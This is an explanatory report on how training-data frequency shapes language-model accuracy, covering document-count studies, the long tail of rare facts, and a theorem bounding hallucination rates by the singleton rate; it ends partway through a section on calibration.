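# Why language models are more reliable on common misconceptions than on rare technical questions: the role of training-data frequency

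## What is the claim, and what does frequency in training data mean?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and most of what it can state about the world comes from the text it was trained on. That text covers some subjects much more than others. Many web pages mention Albert Einstein, while a minor scholar's birthday may appear only in one obituary. According to the frequency account, this unevenness explains a good part of where models are right and wrong, because a model tends to answer better when more documents discuss the subject.

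Current language models usually reject famous myths, even though people wrote their training text and often believe those myths. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked whether models believe such myths, since training text probably includes both pages that promote a myth and pages that refute it. The four models they tested accepted only 8% to 24% of fifty popular psychology myths, far fewer than people do. But in *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), three chatbots endorsed more myths about autism than human respondents did. Models do worse on obscure specifics. The highest accuracy on a test of specialist facts in *All evaluations*, a running table of results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is 68%, so even the leading model fails to answer about a third of the questions correctly. The two tests differ too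 much in format to compare the percentages directly.

### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers assemble a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the corpus.

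The usual penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true, so a false sentence in the corpus changes the parameters in the same way as a true one. A claim that appears in a thousand documents changes them a thousand times.

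Pretraining produces a base model. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this model approximates how language continues in a given context and is not a table of stored completions. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on sample instructions with good responses and on human judgements of which of its answers are better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that post-training can remove some errors that a base model picks up from its corpus, including common misconceptions. This complicates any argument from document counts, since a finished chatbot may reject a myth because of corrections in its corpus, post-training, or both.

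Most of the evidence on frequency comes from closed-book questions, which a model must answer without searching the web or reading a supplied document. These questions come closest to showing what the model retained from training.

### Three quantities inside one word

"Frequency" covers at least three things: how many documents discuss the subject of a question, what share of those documents state an error about it and what share state the correction, and how closely the question as asked matches what the documents discuss. This report uses the division to sort the evidence, and the literature has no standard version of it. The nearest parallel is in Kalai and colleagues, who list separate causes of error: arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, falsehoods copied from the corpus ("garbage in, garbage out"), and questions unlike anything in the training text. The three kinds of frequency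 are instead quantities that one could in principle measure before asking a model anything.

All three quantities favour a correct answer to the question of whether people use only 10% of their brains. There are plenty of documents on the subject. Some repeat the claim, but many deny it, often with "myth" in the title. The question also matches those documents almost word for word, because the people who debunk the claim quote it first.

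Text about whether pupils learn better when lessons suit their preferred learning style (visual, auditory or kinesthetic) is also abundant and uses standard wording, but its content differs. *Dispelling the Myth* recounts a review of the rigorous studies that found too little evidence to justify using the theory in classrooms. But when Newton (2015), in *The Learning Styles Myth is Thriving in Higher Education*, searched two research databases for recent papers on the subject, 89% of them endorsed learning styles, openly or by implication. Newton, Najabat-Lattif and colleagues (2021), in *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education*, found that 91% of 112 papers in the health professions started from the premise that learning styles are useful. In *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, 90.7% of the Ecuadorian university staff who answered the survey believed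 in learning styles. These figures don't measure the share of web documents, and the balance on blogs and news sites could differ, but they make it quite plausible that a pretraining corpus holds more endorsement of learning styles than correction.

A little-known scholar's birthday is a different case because almost no documents mention it, so the share of them that are wrong hardly matters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nobody has spread a false birthday for the model to repeat, but there are 364 wrong dates it could give. The wording of the question isn't the problem either, since it would closely match a scholar's obituary that gave the date.

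The hardest of the four to place is a technical point that amateurs often confuse and experts seldom correct in print, and Lin supplies a possible example. Post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, but many people picture it as a removable safety filter over a neutral core. Specialists take the correct account for granted and may rarely write it down, though nobody seems to have counted. If so, an enormous number of documents discuss chatbots and their training, but few address this point, and loose remarks by non-specialists may make up a large part of those. Someone who asks about "removing the filter" also uses the amateurs' vocabulary, so the question is closer to the documents with the error than to the technical papers without it.

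As the filter example shows, how common a subject is in training data depends on how narrowly the subject is defined. The question is about chatbots, which are among the most discussed topics of the decade, but it is more specifically about what post-training changes, which may be as rarely discussed as the scholar's birthday. The wording of a question also matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separated how often a person or thing appears in the corpus, under any name, from how often the particular name used in the question appears. Both frequencies were associated with higher accuracy, but when the question used the standard name, the overall frequency was the stronger predictor.

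### Counting documents

Entity linking is the most direct of the common ways to estimate how many documents are relevant to a question. Software identifies which person, place or thing each name in the corpus refers to, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as one man. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for 2.1 terabytes of text in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence to get the relevant document count for the question of where Dante was born.

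Counting only documents that name both the question's subject and its answer makes a difference. Among questions where fewer than five documents named both, accuracy no longer correlated with the number that named the subject or the number that named the answer. For example, many documents may mention a scholar while almost none give the scholar's birthday.

The count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked one document by hand for each of 300 quiz questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and about 40% were no help. They also excluded every question with a count of zero because they thought a zero probably meant a linking error, so their data can't be used to tell what happens when a fact is absent. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, used a narrower unit, the sentence. They counted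 every sentence that names both things, even if it does not express the relation between them.

Co-occurrence counts have a serious gap when applied to misconceptions. A page that promotes the claim that people use only 10% of their brains and a page that debunks it both mention brains and 10%, so both are counted the same way. The counts therefore estimate how much a corpus discusses a subject, but show almost nothing about how much of that discussion repeats the error and how much corrects it. Measuring that requires reading the documents or building a classifier to sort them.

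String search is quicker. Tools such as the one that Xu, Liu and Choi (2025) describe in *Infini-gram mini* build an index of a corpus once and can then count any exact sequence of characters in it, in a time that does not grow with the size of the corpus. The price is literalness:

- A change of punctuation, a curly quotation mark or a moved line break makes a different string, so for any given sentence the count is a floor, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains. A broken index also returns zero, and the same paper therefore starts every batch of queries with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which are certain to be there.
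- In the original Infini-gram tool, counts change with capital letters and leading spaces, and a search for two terms together reaches across at most 1,000 tokens, according to *Counting Clues* (2025). Two names at opposite ends of a long article do not register as a pair.
- Short names can overcount. "Us" is an alias of the United States and also an English pronoun.

The easiest way to estimate frequency is to use a stand-in instead of searching the training corpus. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article to estimate how often the web discusses it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

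Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could check page views against actual mentions in training data because the developers of the OLMo models publish their whole training corpus, in this case 7.4 trillion tokens. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.76. This overstates the agreement somewhat, because the sample included only the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned names of each type. Within the least mentioned group, the correlation fell to 0.10. Some of that drop comes from looking at a narrower range, but the most mentioned group, which also covers a narrower range, still showed 0.41. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views with mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, a far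 smaller body of text, and found a correlation of 0.35. Page views are good enough to distinguish Einstein from an obscure scholar, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure scholars has more text written about him, and much of the argument about rare facts depends on differences of that kind.

### When the corpus is secret

Most developers do not publish their training data, so any count for their models is a guess. Kandpal and colleagues estimated the counts for OpenAI's GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a small open corpus to the presumed size of GPT-3's training data. They put the results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain.

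There is some reason to think such guesses put facts in roughly the right order of frequency. Counts of relevant documents for the same quiz questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across five open corpora, even though different teams had collected the text in different ways. A fact that is rare in one corpus is therefore usually rare in the others. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) provides similar evidence without using a corpus. It measured the probability that 22 models assign to various names and found an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views. Neither result shows how many documents in a secret corpus state a particular error, or how many of those the developer filtered out beforehand.

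Even a perfect count would measure only a model's exposure to a fact. A model can store a fact in its parameters and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that this is common in leading models.

### The shape of the long tail

In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe the distribution of facts across documents as roughly a power law, in which a few facts occur very often and most occur rarely. They found no agreed definition of the "long tail", but the simplest is the large number of facts that each appear in only a few documents.

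Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 facts. The most common appears in 1,000 documents, the second most common in 500, the third in 333, and so on, with the nth appearing in 1,000/n documents, rounded down.

| Documents per fact | Number of facts | Share of all appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 10 | 41% |
| 10 to 99 | 90 | 31% |
| 2 to 9 | 400 | 20% |
| 1 | 500 | 7% |

Half the facts appear exactly once, and together they make up 7% of the training data. The ten most common facts make up 41%. Someone who read documents at random would see the same few facts repeatedly and could easily conclude that the corpus covered everything well.

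Real counts are similarly lopsided. Christoph and colleagues matched a standard set of test facts against the whole of English Wikipedia. The median fact fell in a group that starts at eight matching sentences, while some facts had more than a thousand. These facts were chosen for a test, and test questions tend to cover well-known topics. Most questions in TriviaQA, the quiz collection that Kandpal and colleagues used, are about things with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Mallen and colleagues found the same bias in other question sets, so they built their own, with 14,000 questions drawn at random from Wikidata. A model's score on an ordinary quiz set mostly reflects how well it handles the common facts in the top rows of the table.

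## How closely does accuracy follow the number of relevant documents?

To see the effect of frequency, researchers group quiz questions by the number of relevant training documents and score each group separately. In models whose training text is public, accuracy nearly always rises with the number of documents. The pattern is clear across groups, but the document count only weakly predicts whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, and it is least predictive for rare facts.

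### The original experiment

In one of the first large experiments of this kind, Kandpal and colleagues used questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. If a question contained several names, they counted its relevant documents using the name that appeared with the answer in the most documents.

They then tested two families of models whose training text is public: BLOOM, with models from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with models from 125 million to 20 billion. They put four sample questions with answers before each test question to show the model the format. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one on the accepted list.

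"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" grouped questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and plotted the accuracy of each group. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Natural Questions showed the same trend. The scores are out of date, since these models date from 2022 or earlier, but the relationship between document count and accuracy still holds.

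Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points as the number of relevant documents grew a thousandfold, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. If the rise is even, a fact that starts with 10 documents needs 90 more to gain those 10 points, and one that starts with 1,000 needs 9,000 more. By the same arithmetic, a corpus five times as large with the same mix of subjects would add about 7 points. Kandpal and colleagues also expected only small gains from collecting more text.

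Accuracy also depended on model size, and a small model could still fail on questions about facts that appeared very often in its training data. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, although both had trained on the same corpus.

### Are rare questions just harder?

A correlation between document count and accuracy has other possible explanations. Questions about obscure subjects might be inherently harder. Popular subjects might also have clearer and better edited articles, so that a model learns more from each one. Kandpal and colleagues had several pieces of evidence relevant to these explanations.

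Kandpal and colleagues first measured human accuracy. Five people had answered each of the Natural Questions items used here while reading the supporting Wikipedia text, and the researchers marked one person's answer against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the trend in models. The researchers suggest that this is because questions about rare subjects more often ask for a simple fact and the articles are shorter. The human result makes it unlikely that the rare questions were confusing or badly marked. It doesn't show that people would remember obscure facts any better than models do, since these people had the text to read.

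The comparison with people is fairer when the models also have something to read. When Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models a 300-word passage of Wikipedia that contained the right answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare questions. The models then did better on rare questions than on common ones, as people had. The questions were the same, so the difficulty of the rare ones had to do with answering from memory.

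In practice, a search program has to find the right passage, a step called retrieval. Kandpal and colleagues used BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, to add the three best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs to each question. Accuracy improved at every level of frequency, especially for rare facts, where the usual drop disappeared. However, BM25 was slightly worse at finding the right passages for rarer facts.

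Kandpal and colleagues tested this most directly by deleting relevant documents. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large corpus of English web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had, picked 100 questions from each group, removed every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, and the deletion made little difference there.

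This is good evidence that the documents cause the correct answers, with some limits. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general and may explain part of its drop in accuracy. A document that mentions both Dante and Florence usually contains other information about Dante too, so deleting it removed more than the fact in question. Because the experiment compares many documents with none, it can't show whether 1,000 documents are better than 100. It also can't show whether the number of documents matters more than the quality of their writing, because deleting a document removes both.

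Elazar and colleagues (2022) applied causal inference to models that fill in a missing word, and found that simple properties of the training text, such as how often two names occur together, affect the answers. They mainly wanted to know whether models answer by association. Suppose a painter's name often appears near "Florence" because the painter worked there. A model that relies on association will give Florence as the painter's birthplace, and will be right only if the painter happened to be born there. A high count could therefore raise accuracy without the model having learned the fact, and relying on association would cause errors on other questions.

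### How large would a model have to be?

Within each family, larger models did better on rare facts. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. Elsewhere they give 10^15 as an example. They note that the required size varies a lot with the model family and the question set, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of at least a thousand.

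The forecast is best read as applying to models improved only by adding parameters. The line is based on models that differ in size by a factor of about 300, and the forecast extends it by a further factor of millions. Developers have since found other ways to improve models. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) includes results for two open models with about a billion parameters each. OLMo-1B answered 10.4% of a set of mostly obscure questions correctly, and its successor, OLMo-2-1B, answered 13.9%. Both scores are low, but the improvement did not come from a larger model.

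The questions in that comparison come from PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues built. In the same year as the BLOOM experiment, they reached a similar result using Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. Accuracy was much lower for less popular subjects, and retrieval helped most with those. Kandpal and colleagues describe larger models as highly beneficial for rare facts, and list this view of model size as a difference between the two papers.

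Gottesman and colleagues' own models fit the less hopeful view. They trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on the same text, English Wikipedia. The larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on facts with fewer. The largest of these models has less than 1% of BLOOM's 176 billion parameters, so gains on rare facts may begin only in larger models.

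### Counting only documents that answer the question

Kandpal and colleagues' counts include many documents that don't help answer the question. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) uses a stricter count and studies nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web documents.

For each question, a BM25 search picked out the 100 best-matching documents in the corpus, and a program kept those that contained the answer string. Another language model then read the 256 words on either side of the answer and judged whether the passage answered the question, because string matches are often accidental. For example, if the question is whom a particular Justin Bieber song is about, a page may contain the answer, "Rihanna", but no information about the song's subject. Checking the context cut the share of Natural Questions items with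 at least one supporting document from 73.9% to 66.2%.

Gu and colleagues sorted the supported questions into four groups, with 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, and 51 or more verified documents. Accuracy rose across the groups and was more than twice as high in the most frequent group as in the rarest. The result held for models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, and for both Natural Questions and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Because the search stopped at 100 documents, a fact with 60 supporting documents and a fact with 60,000 fell into the same group. The result therefore reveals little about the effect of frequency among very common facts, but it shows that frequency matters even among facts that are not widely known.

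The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models lack the capacity to memorise. A simpler explanation may be that they were too poor at answering questions for the test to show much of what they remembered. They answered fewer than 2% of the supported questions correctly from memory, and under 3% even when given a passage from the corpus that contained the answer.

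*NanoKnow* also includes questions with a count of zero, which the earlier work had excluded. Models of this size almost never answer correctly when the fact is missing from their training text. The official 1.9-billion-parameter model gave an exactly correct answer to 0.8% of the Natural Questions items when the search found no supporting document, compared with 19.6% when it found at least one. For SQuAD, the figures were 1.5% and 11.4%. Some of the unsupported questions are odd, such as one about "last year's" basketball champions, but the difference is large.

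In the same models, supplying a document partly made up for rarity. With a passage of about 200 words from the training corpus, the official model's accuracy on the supported Natural Questions items rose from 22% to 48%, as judged by another language model. Accuracy still increased with frequency, but more slowly, especially on SQuAD. Given SQuAD's original passages, the model answered 74% of questions correctly when its training text had contained the answer and 69% when it had not. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

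Irrelevant passages lowered accuracy. A similar nanochat model scored 49% on Natural Questions when given only the correct passage, and 38% when four irrelevant passages were placed between that passage and the question. Retrieval can replace much of what a model failed to learn from rare documents, but it depends on a search that returns the right text and little irrelevant text.

### Better counts, and what they miss

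Most documents don't repeat a full name in every sentence. An article about a Buffalo Bills player will also call the team "Buffalo" or just "the team". Gottesman and colleagues labelled such references throughout English Wikipedia, using links that editors had added by hand, entity-linking software, and software that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. They divided the articles into 10.5 million passages and recorded which people and things each one mentioned.

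Their method's precision stayed above 97% however many passages they retrieved. When they instead searched for every known alias of a name, precision fell to as low as 27%. Such errors tend to make frequency look less important than it is, because a noisy count correlates less strongly with accuracy than a clean one does.

Of several measures of frequency compared on the same model and the same PopQA questions, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy best. It did better than counts of the subject or the answer alone, and better than page views of either. This also held for models trained on much more than Wikipedia. Some of the weaker correlations in studies that used page views may therefore come from the measure.

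Even this count left much unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps and recorded which facts it had learned and forgotten since the previous test. The model learned about 8% of the facts in the rarest group, those with 1 to 10 passages, and forgot about 5% of those with more than 1,000. It did better on common facts overall, but it both learned and forgot them at higher rates than rare ones.

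The wording of the passages may be part of the reason. Among common facts, those the model answered correctly had a slightly larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, rather than using "he" or "the 47th president". The rarest facts showed no such difference, because nearly all their passages used explicit names. This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether wording affects accuracy by replacing pronouns with names and retraining the model.

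Accuracy also depends on which name the question uses for its subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* tested whether a model gives the same answer when only that name changes. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on PopQA questions, changing the name turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right in 23.7% of pairs. Changes of spelling or punctuation affected answers least, while initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were among the changes that affected them most.

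In the paper's results, frequency also predicts little about whether a model will answer a single question correctly. For Pythia-12B, the correlation between accuracy and how often the corpus mentions the person or thing was 0.142, with the frequency of the particular name held constant. The correlation for the name, with overall frequency held constant, was 0.074. The larger correlation, squared, accounts for about 2% of the remaining variation. Both values are expected to be small because the two frequencies overlap and each calculation removes whatever they share. The paper also counted mentions of the subject alone, which is a poorer measure than counting subject and answer together. Even so, whether the model gets a particular question right depends mostly on factors other than frequency.

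### Adding specificity

One candidate for the missing part is how distinctive the link between subject and answer is. If a football club appears in 400 paragraphs and nearly half of them mention Budapest, the model has a strong cue. If a subject appears in 20 million paragraphs alongside thousands of other places, even a million shared paragraphs may be a weak cue. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, built a measure around this idea. For a subject *s* and an answer *o*, they compute

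I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log [ P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o)) ]

where P(s) is the share of texts that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the answer, and P(s, o) the share that mention both. The fraction compares how often the two appear together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose that 10% of texts mention both. If the subject and the answer each appear in 10% of texts, they always appear together, and with natural logarithms the result is 0.23. If the subject appears in 20% and the answer in 40%, the result is only 0.02, although the number of shared texts is the same.

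Jiang and colleagues then take the logarithm of I, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and raise it to the power 1 + 1/log Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters. Larger models have an exponent closer to 1 and therefore a higher score. They tested this score on 24 models and 12,671 facts of 15 kinds, such as birthplaces and headquarters. They asked about each fact in 20 wordings, and each model answered every wording 20 times.

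The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. "Count" means the logarithm of the number of texts that mention both the subject and the answer. The last two columns cover only the 20% of facts with the fewest such texts.

| Model | Count, all facts | Combined score, all facts | Count, rarest fifth | Combined score, rarest fifth |
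|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

Across all facts, the count alone predicts accuracy fairly well. Among the rarest fifth, it predicts almost nothing for Pythia and GPT-NeoX, while the combined score still fits. This comparison is a little unfair to the count, because selecting the facts with the lowest counts narrows the range of counts more than the range of specificity. But the count's fit of 0.02 is so poor that the count alone is clearly not enough to tell which rare facts a model will get right.

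The fit also depends on using the logarithm of the number of shared texts. When Jiang and colleagues used the raw number, R² was close to zero for nearly every model and never exceeded 0.062. This agrees with the BLOOM curve, in which each additional document raises accuracy by less than the one before.

Including model size barely improves these fits. For Pythia-12B, it raised R² from 0.853 to 0.856. The test could hardly have shown a larger effect, because Jiang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model, so model size (Φ) was the same for every fact in a fit. For Pythia-12B, the size-dependent exponent is about 1.03, which changes a score of 0.50 to 0.49.

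High R² values also need careful reading, because Jiang and colleagues fitted the lines to averages of facts with similar scores, which removes most of the differences between individual facts. For Pythia-12B, the error they report for single facts works out to a typical miss of about 27 percentage points with the combined score and 30 with the count alone. A researcher can therefore predict the average accuracy for a thousand facts of similar frequency quite well and still be far off on any one of them, which explains why the fits in the table are so good while the correlations for single questions are so small.

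Some of the benefit of specificity may come from the questions themselves. The paper's example of a common fact with low accuracy is "Paris is located in", with "Europe" as the expected answer. The two words appear together in nearly 3.8 million paragraphs, but the model scored 4%. Jiang and colleagues point out that it is more likely to answer "France", which is also true. Marking that answer wrong makes common facts look harder than they are. Rare facts may also look too easy if models can guess the answer. The singer Liis Lemsalu appears with "Estonia" in only 160 paragraphs, but GPT-style models may not need to remember the singer's nationality if they can guess it from the name.

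### Results that seem to disagree

Two other papers look at familiarity and find a weak effect or none. Both tested models that could use information beyond what they remembered from training.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different team from that of *Beyond Scaling*) studied why models often fail to correct a wrong answer. A model tried a question, received feedback from a second model that could see the right answer, and tried again up to ten times. The feedback described the mistake without revealing the answer. To test whether models resist correction more on familiar subjects, the team compared the accuracy of Llama-3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, with page views for the subjects and answers in PopQA. They found no consistent pattern. In an appendix, they also report no clear correlation with how often the answer's words occur in training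 data, but they give no statistic.

This differs from a closed-book test in ways that would blur the effect of frequency. Repeated hints give the model several chances to guess and supply information it may not have remembered. The frequency of the answer's words is also the wrong measure, because "actor" and "France" being common words doesn't make it easier to remember which obscure person was an actor or came from France. The team also used only a tenth of PopQA, which is mostly about obscure subjects, for which page views are a poor guide to the amount of text.

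Gottesman and colleagues did find that frequency affects how readily a model accepts new information. They gave their model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The model was less likely to give the false answer when the subject and the true answer often appeared together in its training text. Counting how often the two appeared together is an advantage of their study. Both results can be right, since this study used a much smaller model and a single false statement instead of ten rounds of hints.

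In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reason about a document they have just read. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and made copies with invented names, dates and numbers, keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning required the same. All nine models did slightly worse on the invented versions. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropping from 95.7% to 92.3%.

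The frequency account predicts a small effect here, because the document supplies the facts and the model has little need to remember them. The original topics were all famous, so the experiment compares familiar topics with invented ones and provides little evidence about how accuracy differs between topics with 10 relevant documents and those with 10,000. When models failed a reasoning question about an invented document, they gave the real-world answer in only 1% to 3% of cases. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to work with, even when the model isn't repeating a remembered answer.

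## Why are facts that appear only once or twice learned badly?

Two lines of research bear on this question: a theorem about how often a model will face questions whose answers were never in its training text, and experiments in which researchers add new material to training and track how much the model keeps. The theorem is easy to misread because its formula counts facts that appear exactly once, while the errors it guarantees are on facts that never appear.

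### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow from rules. Anyone who has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair before, but no rule reveals what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday or when a little-known scholar was born. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model can predict text extremely well and still state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, even if its training text contains no errors.

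In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version published in *Nature*. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 365 possible answers.

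The argument depends on an estimate of how often a model will meet a question that its training text never answered, a quantity called the missing mass. Alan Turing found that it can be estimated by dividing the number of items that appear exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample. To see why this works, suppose we remove one statement at random from a corpus. The fact it states will be missing from the rest only if no other statement gave it. The share of such statements is therefore the chance that the removed statement is new to the rest of the corpus, and the next statement from the same source has almost the same chance of being new.

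Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It divides by the number of statements rather than the number of facts, so in the earlier example corpus of 1,000 facts it is 7%, not 50%.

### From generating answers to classifying them

Missing facts don't by themselves prove that a model will state falsehoods, since it could stay silent. To close this gap, Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a yes-or-no task they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and has to label each one. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

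err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability that those statements have in the source of the training text.

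The factor of 2 comes from the way the mixture is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so accepting one adds that much to err_iiv. But the classifier accepts a statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted false statement adds at least twice as much to err.

The classifier may also reject some true statements because the model gave them low probabilities. If δ is small, the model's total probability below the threshold is about as large as the share of training text that those true statements make up. Each of them has probability at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E| and can't account for much of this total. The rest must go to false statements. True statements are only half of the mixture, so the factor is again 2.

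If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the classifier can do no better than chance on that question, because the model would have been the same whichever date was correct. The misclassification rate on such questions is therefore one half on average. The lower bound on errors is twice the misclassification rate, so every question in the missing mass adds its full probability to the bound.

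### The bound and a worked example

Putting these steps together, Kalai and colleagues show that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong answers to question c, with the minimum taken over all questions. The 2 comes from the two acceptable responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The error rate err is measured on questions that appear with the same frequencies as in training.

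Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 birthday statements in a corpus are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%, and a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The singleton rate is the share of statements, not people, that appear only once. If the corpus gives 200 people's birthdays once each and another 800 people's birthdays ten times each, it contains 8,200 statements, and the singleton rate is only 2.4%. Each of the 800 people also comes up in questions ten times as often as each of the 200, so the expected error rate is lower than a count of people would suggest.

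The rule of thumb also needs a large corpus. With N = 1,000, the term containing √N is about 2.4, which makes the bound negative and useless. With 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them singletons, that term is about 0.015 and 2/364 is about 0.005, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that is wrong no more than about 20% of the time in this case, so the bound could not be much higher.

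That model is an ideal learner that memorises every answer in its training text, including those that appear only once (the singletons), and guesses only when it has seen no answer. The theorem uses the singletons to estimate how many facts are missing from the text, and doesn't explain why a real model would fail on a fact it has seen.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem's most important assumption is that the training text contains no errors. The theorem also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail.

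The argument doesn't cover popular myths. Like the names of capital cities, they appear in many documents, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound allows any error rate. A corpus that repeats a myth also violates the assumption that the training text is error-free. Kalai and colleagues don't analyse copied errors formally, so the theorem can't predict what a model learns when its training text contains both true and false versions of a claim.

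Invented references are harder to explain by rarity. Authors list their published articles on their own web pages and CVs, and several indexes list them too, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet models have often made up articles and books. A lower bound on errors allows for additional ones like these, but the missing mass is not the only cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity is another, since even a model with far more parameters than there are articles has to use those parameters for many other kinds of information.

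### Calibration and "I don't know"

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was a 30% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak form of this property, at a single threshold, and pretraining tends to produce it. Suppose all the model's probabilities above the threshold are multiplied by a factor *s*, and then all probabilities are rescaled to total 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the calibration error δ equals the size of the slope of the training loss with respect to *s*, at *s* = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in *s* would reduce the loss, and training should lead to such a change. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

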